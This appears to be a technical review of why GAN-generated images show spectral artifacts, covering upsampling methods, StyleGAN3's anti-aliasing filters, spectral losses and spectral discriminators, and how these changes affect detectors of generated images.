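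Depth is a plausible candidate. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, analysed convolutional networks without nonlinear steps, trained with weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights. In the simplest version, with one filter per layer and $L$ layers, this penalty is equivalent to

$$\lambda L \sum_{k,l} |\hat v(k,l)|^{2/L}$$

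where $\hat v(k,l)$ is the weight that the whole network gives to one frequency. Suppose such a network must reach a given score on one image at the lowest penalty. With a single layer, it does best to weight each frequency in proportion to its strength in the image. With two or more layers, it does best to put all the weight on the strongest frequency and ignore the rest.

Godfrey and colleagues then tested ordinary image classifiers, including some trained on photographs with the low frequencies removed. The classifiers were most sensitive to the frequencies that were strong in their training images, and sensitivity matched frequency strength more closely in deeper networks and with substantial weight decay. This resembles the result of Schwarz and colleagues, but a discriminator has a different task from a classifier. It has to use the frequencies at which real and generated images differ,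 which are not necessarily the strong ones.

Discriminators can also depend too much on faint signals. In *Scaling Transformers for Low-Bitrate High-Quality Speech Coding* (2024), a study of speech compression, the discriminator received normalized spectrograms, which show the strength of each frequency over time. Late in training, extremely weak, inaudible parts of the spectrum had the most influence on its loss. The researchers fixed this by multiplying each value by the square root of its magnitude. Some discriminators can therefore use low-magnitude signals, and input scaling probably matters a great deal.

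Schwarz and colleagues plotted the error in the spectrum relative to the target's power, which may also account for some of the pattern. If a little noise of equal strength at all frequencies remained in the pixels, the relative error would be large only where the target's power is low. Such noise would explain the errors between the two peaks and those in the filtered image without any special insensitivity to faint patterns. The noise would still be a real defect, because detectors that use logarithms respond to relative differences.

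The experiment was small, which limits what it can show about StyleGAN. The highest frequencies are stronger in small images, so the test did not include frequencies as faint as those near the top of StyleGAN's range. A discriminator can also memorize ten labelled images, while StyleGAN's has to classify new generated images at every step. Schwarz and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the number of images, and got consistent results when they trained complete GANs.

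### Small filters as a rival explanation

Khayatkhoei and Elgammal (2020), in *Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trace the problem to the generator's filters. A small filter has few weights, so it cannot treat every frequency independently. Take a symmetric filter with weights $(a, b, a)$ on a long row of values. It multiplies a wave that advances by an angle $\omega$ per pixel by

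$$b + 2a\cos\omega$$

To leave the slowest wave unchanged and remove the fastest, the filter must satisfy $b + 2a = 1$ and $b - 2a = 0$, so $a = 1/4$ and $b = 1/2$. These conditions fix both weights, so a wave with a frequency halfway between the two keeps exactly half its height, whether or not that suits the image.

Their theorem expresses this dependence as a correlation. For a filter $k$ pixels wide on a grid $d$ pixels wide, the correlation between the filter's responses at two diagonally neighbouring frequencies is

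$$\frac{\sin^2(\pi k/d)}{k^2 \sin^2(\pi/d)}$$

In WGAN-GP, one of the GANs they tested, the filters are five pixels wide. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.73 on its 16 by 16 grid and 0.995 on the final 128 by 128 grid, so the final layers have the least freedom to adjust neighbouring frequencies separately. All layers can contribute to the low frequencies, but only the final layers can produce the highest ones without relying on spectral copies. The formula treats high and low frequencies within a layer alike, so high frequencies are at a disadvantage only because of this difference between layers.

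The theorem assumes that the frequencies of an unrestricted filter would vary independently, which may not remain true after training. But a small filter has limited freedom whether or not that assumption holds. Widening the filters reduces the correlation only slowly, and it is still about 0.82 at 31 pixels on a grid of 128. Agnihotri and colleagues tried transposed convolutions up to 31 pixels wide in other kinds of networks and recommend 7 to 11 pixels as a practical compromise.

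### Faces with their frequencies swapped

Khayatkhoei and Elgammal tested whether GANs have trouble learning high frequencies even when those frequencies are strong in the training images. They multiplied each image by $\cos(\pi(x+y))$, which reverses the sign of every second pixel in a checkerboard pattern. This swaps low and high frequencies without losing information. A GAN that handled all frequencies equally well should learn the altered images as easily as the originals. Before computing FID, they reversed the change in both real and generated images so that the scores could be compared with those for the originals.

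They then applied the same change to the generator's output. A generator that had learned to make ordinary faces would now produce frequency-swapped ones, while the discriminator still received swapped images of both kinds. The FID scores on faces were:

| GAN | Ordinary faces | Swapped faces | Swapped faces, swapped output |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 20.97 | 328.72 | 20.70 |
| ProGAN | 8.66 | 23.12 | 17.91 |
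| StyleGAN2 | 6.08 | 343.57 | 7.17 |

Two of the three GANs failed completely on the swapped faces and recovered almost completely once their output was swapped too. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal infer that a discriminator can guide a suitable generator to high frequencies and that the bias lies mainly in the generator. *Forest Parameter Prediction by Multiobjective Deep Learning of Regression Models* (2023) goes further and calls this proof that the discriminator is not responsible.

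That reading is too strong. The altered generator has the same task as with ordinary images, so the comparison between the first and last columns mostly measures the discriminator's response to the swap. ProGAN's FID roughly doubled, and StyleGAN2's FID on bedrooms rose from 22.49 to 67.85 in the same test. More importantly, swapped images have strong high frequencies, and Schwarz and colleagues found that discriminators work well when high frequencies are strong. The experiment therefore does not show how discriminators respond to the faint high frequencies of ordinary photographs.

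The type of upsampling may explain the failures better than the size of the filters. WGAN-GP and ProGAN both use nearest-neighbour interpolation, which removes a checkerboard that alternates from pixel to pixel. In swapped faces, that checkerboard carries the average brightness of the original. WGAN-GP has only one convolution after its last upsampling step, and a convolution cannot restore a frequency missing from its input. Only edge effects and the function that limits the final pixel values could restore some of the checkerboard. ProGAN, which performed much better, has more nonlinear steps after its last upsampling, and these can create new frequencies. StyleGAN2 uses bilinear interpolation, which suppresses high frequencies more strongly than nearest-neighbour interpolation does.

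The generator test by Schwarz and colleagues is also evidence that small filters are not the main cause. All four generators used filters of the same width, yet those with zero insertion and reshaping learned the high-frequency peak as quickly as the low-frequency one. Small filters may still limit how precisely a generator can shape a natural spectrum, but an artificial spectrum with two peaks hardly tests this.

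For ordinary photographs, Khayatkhoei and Elgammal computed FID after removing more and more of the low frequencies from both real and generated images. At first, FID got worse (higher) for all three GANs, which suggests that the GANs matched the remaining high frequencies less well. In the 2022 version of their paper, they checked the method by adding noise to real photographs. As they removed low frequencies, FID rose in the same way if the noise was in the high frequencies, and fell if it was in the low frequencies or spread over all of them.

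They also point out that higher resolution can hide the problem. A feather pattern that changes colour 64 times across a picture is at the Nyquist limit when the picture is 128 pixels wide, but is a low frequency at 1024 pixels. When they trained StyleGAN2 on 1024 by 1024 pixel images of fractal snowflakes, which have strong detail at the finest scale, it still matched low frequencies better than high ones.

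A bias against high frequencies cannot explain every artifact, however. Schwarz and colleagues note that StyleGAN2's images have too much power at the highest frequencies, although bilinear interpolation should produce too little. Their explanation for discriminators covers both excess and shortage, because a discriminator that gives little weight to low-power frequencies will barely penalize errors there.

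### Spectral bias

Many papers relate these findings to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a fully connected network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves from 200 points on a line. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency ones had up to ten times the amplitude, so it cannot have learned the high-frequency waves later because they were weaker.

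In this experiment, Rahaman and colleagues measured frequency as how quickly a network's single output changes as its input changes, whereas an image's spectrum describes how values change from one output pixel to the next. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal observe that a bias in one does not imply a bias in the other. Schwarz and colleagues use the term "frequency bias" for images to distinguish the two.

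Convolutional generators can nevertheless learn low spatial frequencies before high ones. Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, trained a convolutional network to turn fixed noise into a row of values containing two equally strong waves. The network took 45 training steps to learn the wave that repeated 5 times across the row and 151 to learn the one that repeated 50 times. A fully connected network learned both at the same rate. Greater depth widened the gap, but greater width narrowed it, and networks with 1,280 channels per layer generally learned the higher-frequency wave first. *On Measuring and Controlling the Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior* (2021) found that networks learned low frequencies first when reconstructing damaged photographs.

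These results make it unlikely that convolution has a fixed preference for low frequencies. The outcome depends on the network's width and depth and, in the tests by Schwarz and colleagues, on its upsampling. However, *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (2026) suggests that concentrating on low frequencies early in training can permanently reduce a model's ability to produce high ones. It describes an image generator, trained without a discriminator on patterns with only two frequencies, that learned the low one quickly and never learned the high one.

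Spectral bias in Rahaman and colleagues' sense may apply more directly to the discriminator, which turns an image into a single number. To penalize a faint pattern of any spatial frequency, the discriminator must change its output steeply over a short distance in pixel space, and Rahaman and colleagues found that networks learn such rapid changes late. This would produce the insensitivity to low magnitude that Schwarz and colleagues reported, but none of these experiments tested the connection. An experiment could test it by varying the strength of a pattern at a fixed spatial frequency and measuring how long a discriminator takes to detect it.

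## Changing the generator's upsampling instead of the judge

Schwarz and colleagues found that a generator with zero insertion can stop producing checkerboard artifacts if the loss penalizes them enough, but they tested this on ten images with known targets. In *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) ran a complementary test on complete GANs. They changed only the generator's last upsampling step, keeping the loss, the training procedure and the discriminator's design the same. They were testing the claim, made by Dzanic and colleagues among others, that deep networks are systematically unable to reproduce the highest frequencies of photographs.

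### Why the last step sets the highest frequencies

A grid of 64 by 64 values can hold at most 32 cycles in each direction. On the scale of the reduced spectrum for a 128-by-128-pixel image, the highest diagonal frequency on that grid lies at $r = 0.5$. Anything beyond this radius must arise when the generator doubles the grid to 128 by 128 or in later layers. The excess that Dzanic and colleagues reported lies above $r = 0.75$, so earlier layers cannot produce it directly, though they still affect it by supplying the values that the last upsampling step copies.

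Chandrasegaran and colleagues split the generator's last upsampling step into scaling and convolution with learned kernels, then varied both. They used DCGAN, LSGAN and WGAN-GP, three GANs with the same networks but different losses, trained on CelebA's celebrity faces. The original generators use transposed convolutions with 4-by-4 kernels throughout. For the variants, they scaled by zero insertion, nearest-neighbour interpolation or bilinear interpolation. With each kind of scaling, they tried one convolution with kernels 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide, and three convolutions with kernels 5 pixels wide. Including the originals, this made 39 trained GANs.

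### Zero insertion against interpolation

All 15 GANs with zero insertion, including the three originals, had too much power at the highest frequencies. Neither larger kernels nor additional convolutions removed the excess. Chandrasegaran and colleagues count 22 of the 24 GANs with interpolation as free of it.

They judged this by eye from reduced spectra averaged over 4,000 images. In the text they mention three irregular cases, not two: LSGAN with the smallest kernels after either kind of interpolation, and DCGAN with nearest-neighbour interpolation and three convolutions. The count depends on how strictly one judges an uneven curve, but the contrast with zero insertion holds either way.

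They then tried the detector by Dzanic and colleagues, which fits a curve to the top quarter of the reduced spectrum. For each GAN, they trained it on photographs and on images from the original generator, then tested it on images from the altered ones. With kernels of 5 by 5, it recognized these shares of the generated images:

| Scaling in the last step | DCGAN | LSGAN | WGAN-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
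| Zero insertion | 84.82% | 88.16% | 99.75% |
| Nearest-neighbour | 0.09% | 0.34% | 0.14% |
| Bilinear | 0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Across all the kernel settings, the detector caught less than 0.5% of the images made with interpolation and at least 67% of those made with zero insertion. Replacing its majority vote with a small neural network raised the highest detection rate for interpolation to only 4.6%. Results on photographs of bedrooms were similar.

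These rates are weaker evidence of a correct spectrum than they appear. The detectors had learned from generated images with too much high-frequency power, so they would also pass an image with too little, because it would resemble a photograph more than it resembled those examples. The averaged spectra are better evidence that the generators with interpolation came close to the photographs.

StarGAN, which changes attributes such as hair colour in a photograph, produced a suitable spectrum at 256 by 256 pixels only with bilinear interpolation. The detector caught 64.3% of its images with zero insertion, 52.1% with nearest-neighbour interpolation and none with bilinear interpolation. Nearest-neighbour interpolation leaves stronger spectral copies than bilinear interpolation does. This is consistent with the StarGAN result but does not explain why nearest-neighbour interpolation was good enough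 for the other three GANs, and Chandrasegaran and colleagues leave that question open. They present their GANs as counterexamples to the claim that GANs are generally unable to reproduce the spectrum of real images, and do not claim that changing the last upsampling step will always help.

### What the discriminator contributed

The original generators did not lack the capacity for a better spectrum. In one dimension, nearest-neighbour interpolation followed by a kernel with the weights $(a, b, c)$ gives exactly the same output as zero insertion followed by the kernel

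$$(a,\; a+b,\; b+c,\; c)$$

In an image, a 3-by-3 kernel becomes a 4-by-4 kernel in the same way. The last layer of the original generators, a transposed convolution with 4-by-4 kernels, could therefore have learned to reproduce nearest-neighbour interpolation with 3-by-3 kernels exactly. In DCGAN and WGAN-GP, however, only the version with interpolation followed the photographs' spectrum. Training the original version did not reach the weights that would have given the same result.

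Both versions of the generator were trained against discriminators of the same design. The experiment shows that training with this design can produce either spectrum, depending on the generator's last step. Each run trained its own discriminator, and the final weights differed, so the experiment does not show that a single network would accept both spectra.

The most plausible explanation is that the generator's starting point largely determined the outcome. Interpolation weakens the spectral copies before any learning, while zero insertion relies on the learned kernels to weaken them. The kernels after interpolation could strengthen the copies again, but nothing in these runs seems to have rewarded that. A good spectrum in a GAN with interpolation therefore does not prove that its discriminator penalized high-frequency errors, because the generator may have had few such errors from the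 start.

Chandrasegaran and colleagues found the same pattern without a discriminator. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, on 512-by-512-pixel images of faces. The rebuilt images had excess high frequencies when the network upsampled by zero insertion, but not when it used either kind of interpolation. The detector caught 94.8% of the zero-insertion images and none of the interpolated ones. At these frequencies, GAN training corrected the generator's default spectrum no better than a reconstruction loss did.

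These results fit Schwarz and colleagues' conclusion that upsampling alone does not explain the artifacts. Upsampling determines which errors the generator starts with, and a weak training signal does not correct them. The errors would also persist if the generator could not learn from an adequate signal, but the success of Schwarz and colleagues' spectral loss makes that explanation less likely.

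### Better FID with the worse spectrum

FID did not favour the generators with the better spectra. These are the scores on faces for the original GANs and four of the altered versions:

| Last upsampling step | DCGAN | LSGAN | WGAN-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transposed convolution, 4 by 4 (original) | 88.6 | 73.3 | 60.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour, 3 by 3 | 93.5 | 74.1 | 58.4 |
| Zero insertion, 5 by 5 | 69.1 | 60.3 | 47.7 |
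| Nearest-neighbour, 5 by 5 | 87.5 | 70.7 | 48.7 |
| Bilinear, 5 by 5 | 84.7 | 78.7 | 52.2 |

Zero insertion had the best FID in 11 of the 12 comparisons that varied only the scaling and kept the GAN and kernels the same. The exception was WGAN-GP with three convolutions. A researcher who chose among these generators by FID would nearly always have picked one with excess high frequencies.

This does not mean that the excess itself improves FID. The original transposed convolution also inserts zeros, yet it scored much worse than zero insertion with 5-by-5 kernels. The transposed convolution's scores are close to those of nearest-neighbour interpolation with 3-by-3 kernels, which its last layer could have reproduced exactly. Each score also appears to come from a single training run, so chance may account for some of the differences.

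### Traces that remain after the change

Images with a correct average at high frequencies can still be detected. Frank and colleagues found with StyleGAN, and Zhang and colleagues with CycleGAN, that detectors can learn to recognize images from generators that use interpolation.

The GANs that Chandrasegaran and colleagues altered probably carry additional traces, because their earlier upsampling steps still use transposed convolutions. The step from 32 to 64 values copies the zero-frequency component to 32 cycles across the image, producing a pattern that repeats every four pixels in the final 128 by 128 output. Nearest-neighbour interpolation in the last step keeps about 71% of this pattern's amplitude and bilinear interpolation keeps 50%, so later layers would have to remove what remains.

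That pattern lies at $r \approx 0.35$, well below the range that Dzanic and colleagues' detector uses, and the reduced spectrum would dilute its sharp peaks. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025) reports that generated images often have peaks at periods of 4, 8 or 16 pixels, which stand out once a filter has removed most of the image's content. To preserve such differences, the detector in *AIGI-26* (2026), a benchmark for detecting generated images, divides the spectrum into four directions as well as 16 distance bands. It also measures how phase varies between neighbouring frequencies, which a power spectrum leaves out.

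Chandrasegaran and colleagues found no excess of high frequencies in street scenes generated by CRN and IMLE, but the detector that Wang and colleagues trained on ProGAN ranked the same kind of images almost perfectly. The "real" images in that test were video-game frames, which may have made the task easier.

### Texture that sticks to the pixel grid

Karras and colleagues changed the generator's signal processing much more thoroughly in StyleGAN3 to fix what they call "texture sticking", a flaw that is hard to notice in a single image. When they gradually changed StyleGAN2's input to produce a moving sequence, heads and faces moved, but much of the fine texture stayed at the same pixels.

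Karras and colleagues showed the effect in two ways. First, they averaged images generated from a small neighbourhood of one input. If all the detail moved with the object, the average would be evenly blurred, but in StyleGAN2's average the fur remained sharp in places. Second, they took the same short column of pixels from every frame of a sequence and placed the columns side by side. This produced horizontal streaks because most hairs had stayed where they were, whereas moving hairs would have produced a changing pattern.

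The spectral copies explain how a generator can acquire detail that does not move. Suppose the pattern on a grid of $N$ values moves sideways by a fraction $d$ of the image's width. The move multiplies the wave at frequency $k$ by $e^{-2\pi i k d}$. Zero insertion then gives the copy at frequency $k + N$ the same factor. To move along with the pattern, that copy would need the factor

$$e^{-2\pi i (k+N) d}$$

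The copy therefore moves by the wrong distance. For $k = 0$ the factor is 1, so the copy of the zero-frequency component does not move, however far the pattern moves. Interpolation makes these copies fainter but does not remove all of them.

Karras and colleagues identify this faint imprint of the pixel grid as one of two sources of aliasing. The other is the nonlinear step after each convolution, which creates frequencies too high for the grid to represent. They found that a network can amplify even slight aliasing and combine it over several scales into textures with fixed positions. Image borders and the random noise that StyleGAN2 adds to each pixel also give the network information about position.

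### Why the discriminator did not penalize sticking

The discriminator receives images separately, but texture sticking shows up only across images. A generator could therefore match the distribution of photographs exactly and still have textures that stick. The GAN loss depends on how often each image appears, not on which random numbers produce it. If we reassigned a perfect generator's images among its inputs without changing how often each appears, the optimal discriminator would still output 1/2 for every image, but a sequence made by gradually changing the input could look completely different.

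Sticking is therefore not a blind spot in the sense used so far, which requires a difference between real and generated images. The aliasing behind it can also cause such a difference, for example if the same grid pattern recurs in many images. But even a discriminator with no weakness at high frequencies could not penalize the sticking itself without sequences or other information about which images belong together.

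StyleGAN2's training may have worsened the problem. One of its additional penalties discourages large changes in the image when the input changes slightly, and Karras and colleagues point out that this encourages textures to stay in place.

### Redesigned filters

Karras and colleagues treated each grid inside the generator as samples of a continuous image, then changed every operation so that shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount. They replaced bilinear interpolation with a sinc filter cut off smoothly by a Kaiser window, which lets the designer choose how sharply the filter separates low frequencies from high ones. Each output value depends on six input values along each axis.

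In most layers they also lowered the filter's cutoff. A filter with its cutoff exactly at the Nyquist frequency still passes waves just above that frequency at half their height. Lowering the cutoff reduced this to about 1%, which raised the suppression from 6 to 40 decibels, but it also left each grid holding less detail than its size would allow. The layers at the highest resolution kept the original cutoff because the final image has to be sharp.

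For the nonlinear steps, the generator temporarily doubles the resolution, applies the nonlinear function on the finer grid, filters out the frequencies that the original grid cannot represent, and returns to the original resolution. The team also removed the noise inputs and calculated a ten-pixel margin around the image, so that the borders would carry less information about position.

They measured the result by comparing two procedures: shifting the generator's first grid before generating the image, and generating the image before shifting it. With $g$ for the generator, $z_0$ for its first grid and $t_x$ for a shift by $x$, the score in decibels is

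$$\text{EQ-T} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{I_{\max}^2}{\mathbb{E}\big(g(t_x(z_0)) - t_x(g(z_0))\big)^2}$$

where $I_{\max}$ is the full range of pixel values. Like PSNR, it rises as the difference shrinks. On faces of 256 by 256 pixels, the scores changed as follows:

| Generator after each change | FID | EQ-T |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 with an input that can shift | 4.79 | 16.2 |
| Noise removed, design simplified | 5.21 | 19.5 |
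| New upsampling filters and margins | 6.02 | 24.6 |
| Filtered nonlinear steps | 6.35 | 30.6 |
| Lower cutoffs | 4.78 | 43.9 |
| Input position learned for each image | 4.64 | 45.2 |
| Filters adjusted layer by layer (StyleGAN3-T) | 4.62 | 63.0 |

The two steps that introduced the better filters both reduced sticking, but together they made FID about 22% worse. FID recovered only with the lower cutoffs. On the standard face photographs at 1024 by 1024 pixels, the modified StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3-T had nearly equal FID, 2.70 and 2.79, while EQ-T rose from 13.6 to 61.2, which means the typical error fell from about 53 brightness levels out of 255 to about a fifth of one level.

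The discriminator's design stayed the same in all these experiments, and Karras and colleagues expect further gains from changing it too. In StyleGAN3's faces, for example, the teeth do not move correctly when the head turns. The researchers suspect that the discriminator had learned to score images higher when the front teeth were at certain pixel positions.

They also compared average spectra over 70,000 images and report that StyleGAN3's closely follow those of the training photographs. They plotted horizontal and diagonal frequencies separately, which would have made upsampling peaks easier to see than in a spectrum averaged over directions. However, a close match on average does not rule out flaws in individual images. *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022), which presents a competing generator, relies on visual inspection and describes bands across the skin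 in nearly every one of StyleGAN3's selected sample faces and almost hexagonal patterns in a pair of glasses.

The redesigned generator has little access to the pixel grid, so it also has trouble reproducing images whose flaws follow that grid. Karras and colleagues had to rebuild a collection of animal photographs because poor resizing had left jagged edges that kept their networks from training properly. They expect similar trouble with low-quality JPEG files. If the training photographs contain such marks and the generated images don't, a detector can use their absence to tell the two apart.

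### Upsampling in GANs of 2025 and 2026

Recent GANs have not generally adopted StyleGAN3's filters. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) stripped StyleGAN2 down to a minimal network and rebuilt it as R3GAN, with a new loss and more modern layers. They upsample by interpolation to avoid the checkerboards of transposed convolution, and chose bilinear interpolation "for simplicity". *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (2026) adapts R3GAN to fill gaps in time series and uses a similar filter with weights in the ratio 1:2:1.

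R3GAN's FID on 256 by 256 pixel faces was 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2 and 3.92 and 4.81 for the two versions of StyleGAN3. These scores gave little reason to keep the more computationally demanding filters. The main evaluation covers FID and image diversity but includes no spectra. StyleGAN2 has excess power at the highest frequencies despite its bilinear interpolation, so the choice of interpolation is not enough to determine whether R3GAN has the same flaw. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025), a benchmark for detectors, includes R3GAN, but a detection score alone would not show which frequencies differ.

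R3GAN's loss could matter too. Huang and colleagues penalize steep changes in the discriminator's output around both real and generated images, because training in a small test diverged when they used only the R1 penalty on real images. If limiting steepness makes a discriminator less responsive to faint patterns, as suggested earlier for R1, the additional penalty might strengthen the effect. Measuring the spectra of R3GAN trained with and without the additional penalty would test this.

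Other recent GANs no longer generate pixels directly. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) trains a GAN on compressed images, each a grid of 32 by 32 positions. A pretrained, frozen autoencoder turns the generated grid into an image of 256 by 256 pixels. The generator's last layer computes values for small blocks and arranges them into the grid. This resembles the reshaping that left excess high frequencies in the generators tested by Schwarz and colleagues, although here any excess would first appear in the compressed grid.

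The discriminator in this design also works on compressed grids, comparing compressed photographs with the generator's output. It never receives the pixels that the decoder produces, so even a perfect discriminator could not penalize traces that the decoder adds.

*Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) kept this arrangement and lowered FID on ImageNet from 2.18 to 1.56. Its discriminator evaluates the compressed image at four resolutions, and an added loss keeps the generator's intermediate outputs consistent with the final one. This loss compares values within the compressed grid, so it cannot correct the decoder's pixels either.

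## Spectral penalties and second discriminators

Chandrasegaran and colleagues improved the spectra of GAN images without changing the loss or the discriminator's design. Other researchers changed the training signal by adding a spectral penalty to the generator's loss, giving the discriminator information about frequencies, or training a second discriminator on that information.

### A spectral term in the generator's loss

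Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, extended the generator's loss to

$$L = L_{\text{generator}} + \lambda L_{\text{spectral}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. That term applies binary cross-entropy, normally a classification loss, to the reduced spectrum:

$$L_{\text{spectral}} = -\frac{1}{M/2-1}\sum_i \Big(a_i\log q_i + (1-a_i)\log(1-q_i)\Big)$$

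Here $M$ is the image width in pixels, $a_i$ is the average power of photographs at frequency radius $i$, and $q_i$ is the power of the generated image at the same radius. Durall and colleagues divided the values by the power at zero frequency to scale them to between 0 and 1, and estimated the averages from 1,000 photographs. The term is smallest when $q_i = a_i$ at every radius.

Durall and colleagues first tested their spectral loss on an autoencoder that halved the size of an image and enlarged it again. Neither one nor three layers of 3-by-3 filters after the upsampling step could correct the spectrum, but three layers of 5-by-5 filters removed most of the error. They therefore added three 5-by-5 layers after the last upsampling step in their GANs, along with the spectral loss. With both changes, the average spectra of four GANs followed those of CelebA's photographs much more closely.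 In DCGAN and LSGAN, FID also stayed low and steady during training, while the versions without the loss were unstable or failed to improve.

As written, the formula still gives faint frequencies little weight. If $a_i$ is small and the generated image has twice the correct power, the term rises above its minimum by about $0.3\,a_i$ before averaging over radii, or 0.00003 for a target of 1/10,000. The logarithmic loss that Schwarz and colleagues used in their generator test is 0.48 for the same error at any radius.

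The term also pulls every generated image toward the same average. Suppose half the photographs have a power of 1 at some frequency and the other half a power of 3. The term would push every generated image toward 2, which matches none of the photographs. Jung and Keuper (2020), in *Spectral Distribution Aware Image Generation*, raise this objection and show that face photographs vary widely at high frequencies. They sorted the photographs into two groups by the strength of their highest frequency. The sorting method always returns two groups, so it does not prove that there are two natural kinds of photograph, but the wide spread is enough for their argument.

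### Did the spectral term work?

A penalty can influence training only if the software computes how the penalty changes with the generator's parameters. If the software treats the penalty as a constant, the penalty's gradient is zero. In a supplement to their paper, Chandrasegaran and colleagues report that the method by Durall and colleagues passes no gradient from the spectral difference and in effect only rescales the generator's loss. Rescaling the loss changes the size of its gradient but not the direction. Many GANs also use the Adam optimizer, which cancels much of the rescaling because it divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size.

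Chandrasegaran and colleagues also found that the published code used nearest-neighbour interpolation in the last upsampling step, followed by three layers of 5-by-5 filters. In their own tests, this design had produced a good spectrum without the spectral term, though less clearly for DCGAN than for LSGAN and WGAN-GP.

The published code also produced worse FID than that design without the term. On CelebA, FID rose from 73.6 to 99.2 for DCGAN, from 78.3 to 86.2 for LSGAN, and from 55.5 to 60.8 for WGAN-GP. If no gradient came from the spectrum, these differences must come from the rescaling, other training settings or chance.

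Jung and Keuper could not confirm the gain in stability either, although Margret Keuper had helped develop the spectral term. They ran the published implementation five times on 64 by 64 pixel images of faces, and two runs collapsed before epoch 200 of 500. Frank and colleagues had also tried adding a spectral term, which either had no effect or made training collapse.

When Chen and colleagues added a term of this kind to SNGAN, FID improved from 25.87 to 16.95 on bedroom images and by more than a point on each of two collections of small photographs. This is good evidence for the idea if their version passed a gradient, but if they reused the published code, the improvement needs another explanation.

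The objection therefore weakens the evidence from Durall and colleagues' GANs, but it doesn't show that spectral losses can't work. Schwarz and colleagues' logarithmic loss removed checkerboard artifacts from a generator with known target images.

### Focusing on the largest errors

Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Focal Frequency Loss for Image Reconstruction and Synthesis*, compare the full Fourier transforms of two images, including the position of each wave. Let $F_r(u,v)$ be the transform of the real image and $F_f(u,v)$ that of the generated one. Their loss is

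$$\text{FFL} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{u,v} w(u,v)\,|F_r(u,v)-F_f(u,v)|^2, \qquad w(u,v) = |F_r(u,v)-F_f(u,v)|^{\alpha}$$

for images of $M$ by $N$ pixels. They set $\alpha = 1$ and rescale the weights so that the frequency with the largest error has a weight of 1. The software treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient.

Without the weights, Parseval's theorem makes this loss equivalent to squared pixel error. The weights direct training toward the frequencies with the largest errors, which Jiang and colleagues call "hard" frequencies. When they trained a simple autoencoder on 64-by-64-pixel faces, adding the loss raised PSNR from 20.0 to 21.7 decibels and lowered FID from 97.0 to 83.8. On a collection of textures, PSNR hardly changed and FID fell from 246.9 to 240.4.

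But a large error in absolute terms is rarely an error at a faint frequency. If a generator omits a wave 1/512 as high as the strongest one, the squared error is 1/262,000 of what omitting the strongest wave would cost. With the weights, it is about 1/134 million. If gradient descent could adjust every pixel freely, the error $e$ at each frequency would follow

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -c\,|e|\,e$$

so an error 512 times smaller would also shrink 512 times more slowly in relative terms. Under plain squared error, both would shrink at the same relative rate. In this form, the loss may sharpen a blurry reconstruction, but it is poorly suited to the faint traces that detectors find.

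The formula also requires a matching real image for each generated one. Autoencoders and many image translators have such pairs, but a GAN that starts from random numbers does not. Jiang and colleagues still tried the loss on StyleGAN2.

### A second discriminator for the spectrum

Jung and Keuper wanted the generator to reproduce the whole range of spectra in the photographs instead of the average spectrum, so they trained a second discriminator on reduced spectra. Its single layer computes a weighted sum of the values at all radii and converts it into a probability. For an image 1024 pixels wide, this discriminator adds only 726 parameters. Each discriminator has its own loss, and the generator learns from the average of the two.

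Jung and Keuper kept the larger filters and extra layers that Durall and colleagues had introduced, and first tested these changes alone. On faces of 64 by 64 pixels, the changes lowered FID from 17.7 to 15.3 in DCGAN and from 18.4 to 15.5 in LSGAN. The average spectra also moved closer to those of the photographs, but the accuracy of a linear classifier of reduced spectra rose from about 82% to 92% for DCGAN and from 86% to 98% for LSGAN. They conclude that the ordinary discriminator does not give the generator the signal it needs to match the spectra.

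They propose measuring the match with a "cloaking score", $1 - 2|a - 0.5|$, where $a$ is the accuracy of the linear classifier. A score of 1 means the classifier does no better than chance, and a score of 0 means it makes no errors. When $a$ is above one half, the score equals $1 - (2a-1)$, or 1 minus the lower bound on the total variation distance.

Jung and Keuper then tested two detectors that use reduced spectra. One had learned from images by GANs without any spectral correction, and the other was retrained on images from the GAN under test. These are the results for DCGAN with the extended generator:

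| Image width | Training | FID | Old detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Ordinary | 15.3 | 89% | 89% |
| 64 | Spectral term by Durall and colleagues | 29.9 | 49% | 82% |
| 64 | Spectral discriminator | 15.6 | 50% | 58% |
| 128 | Ordinary | 19.9 | 99% | 99% |
| 128 | Spectral term by Durall and colleagues | 41.9 | 51% | 98% |
| 128 | Spectral discriminator | 19.9 | 50% | 69% |
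| 256 | Ordinary | 20.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 256 | Spectral term by Durall and colleagues | 29.8 | 50% | 99% |
| 256 | Spectral discriminator | 20.9 | 50% | 93% |

Both remedies reduced the old detector's accuracy to chance at every size. Retraining the detector restored almost all of its accuracy against the spectral term at the two larger sizes, and much of it against the spectral discriminator at the largest. A 50% score from an old detector is therefore a poor measure of how well the spectra match.

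The 93% is surprising because the retrained detector in this table is a logistic regression, which, like the spectral discriminator, computes a weighted sum of the reduced spectrum. The discriminator could represent a rule much like the detector's, but training did not remove the difference the detector uses. The generator may have been unable to fool both discriminators at once, or the spectral discriminator may have adapted too slowly as the generator changed. Scaling could also matter, since Jung and Keuper don't mention applying a logarithm to the discriminator's input, and without one a linear rule needs very large weights to use the faint frequencies.

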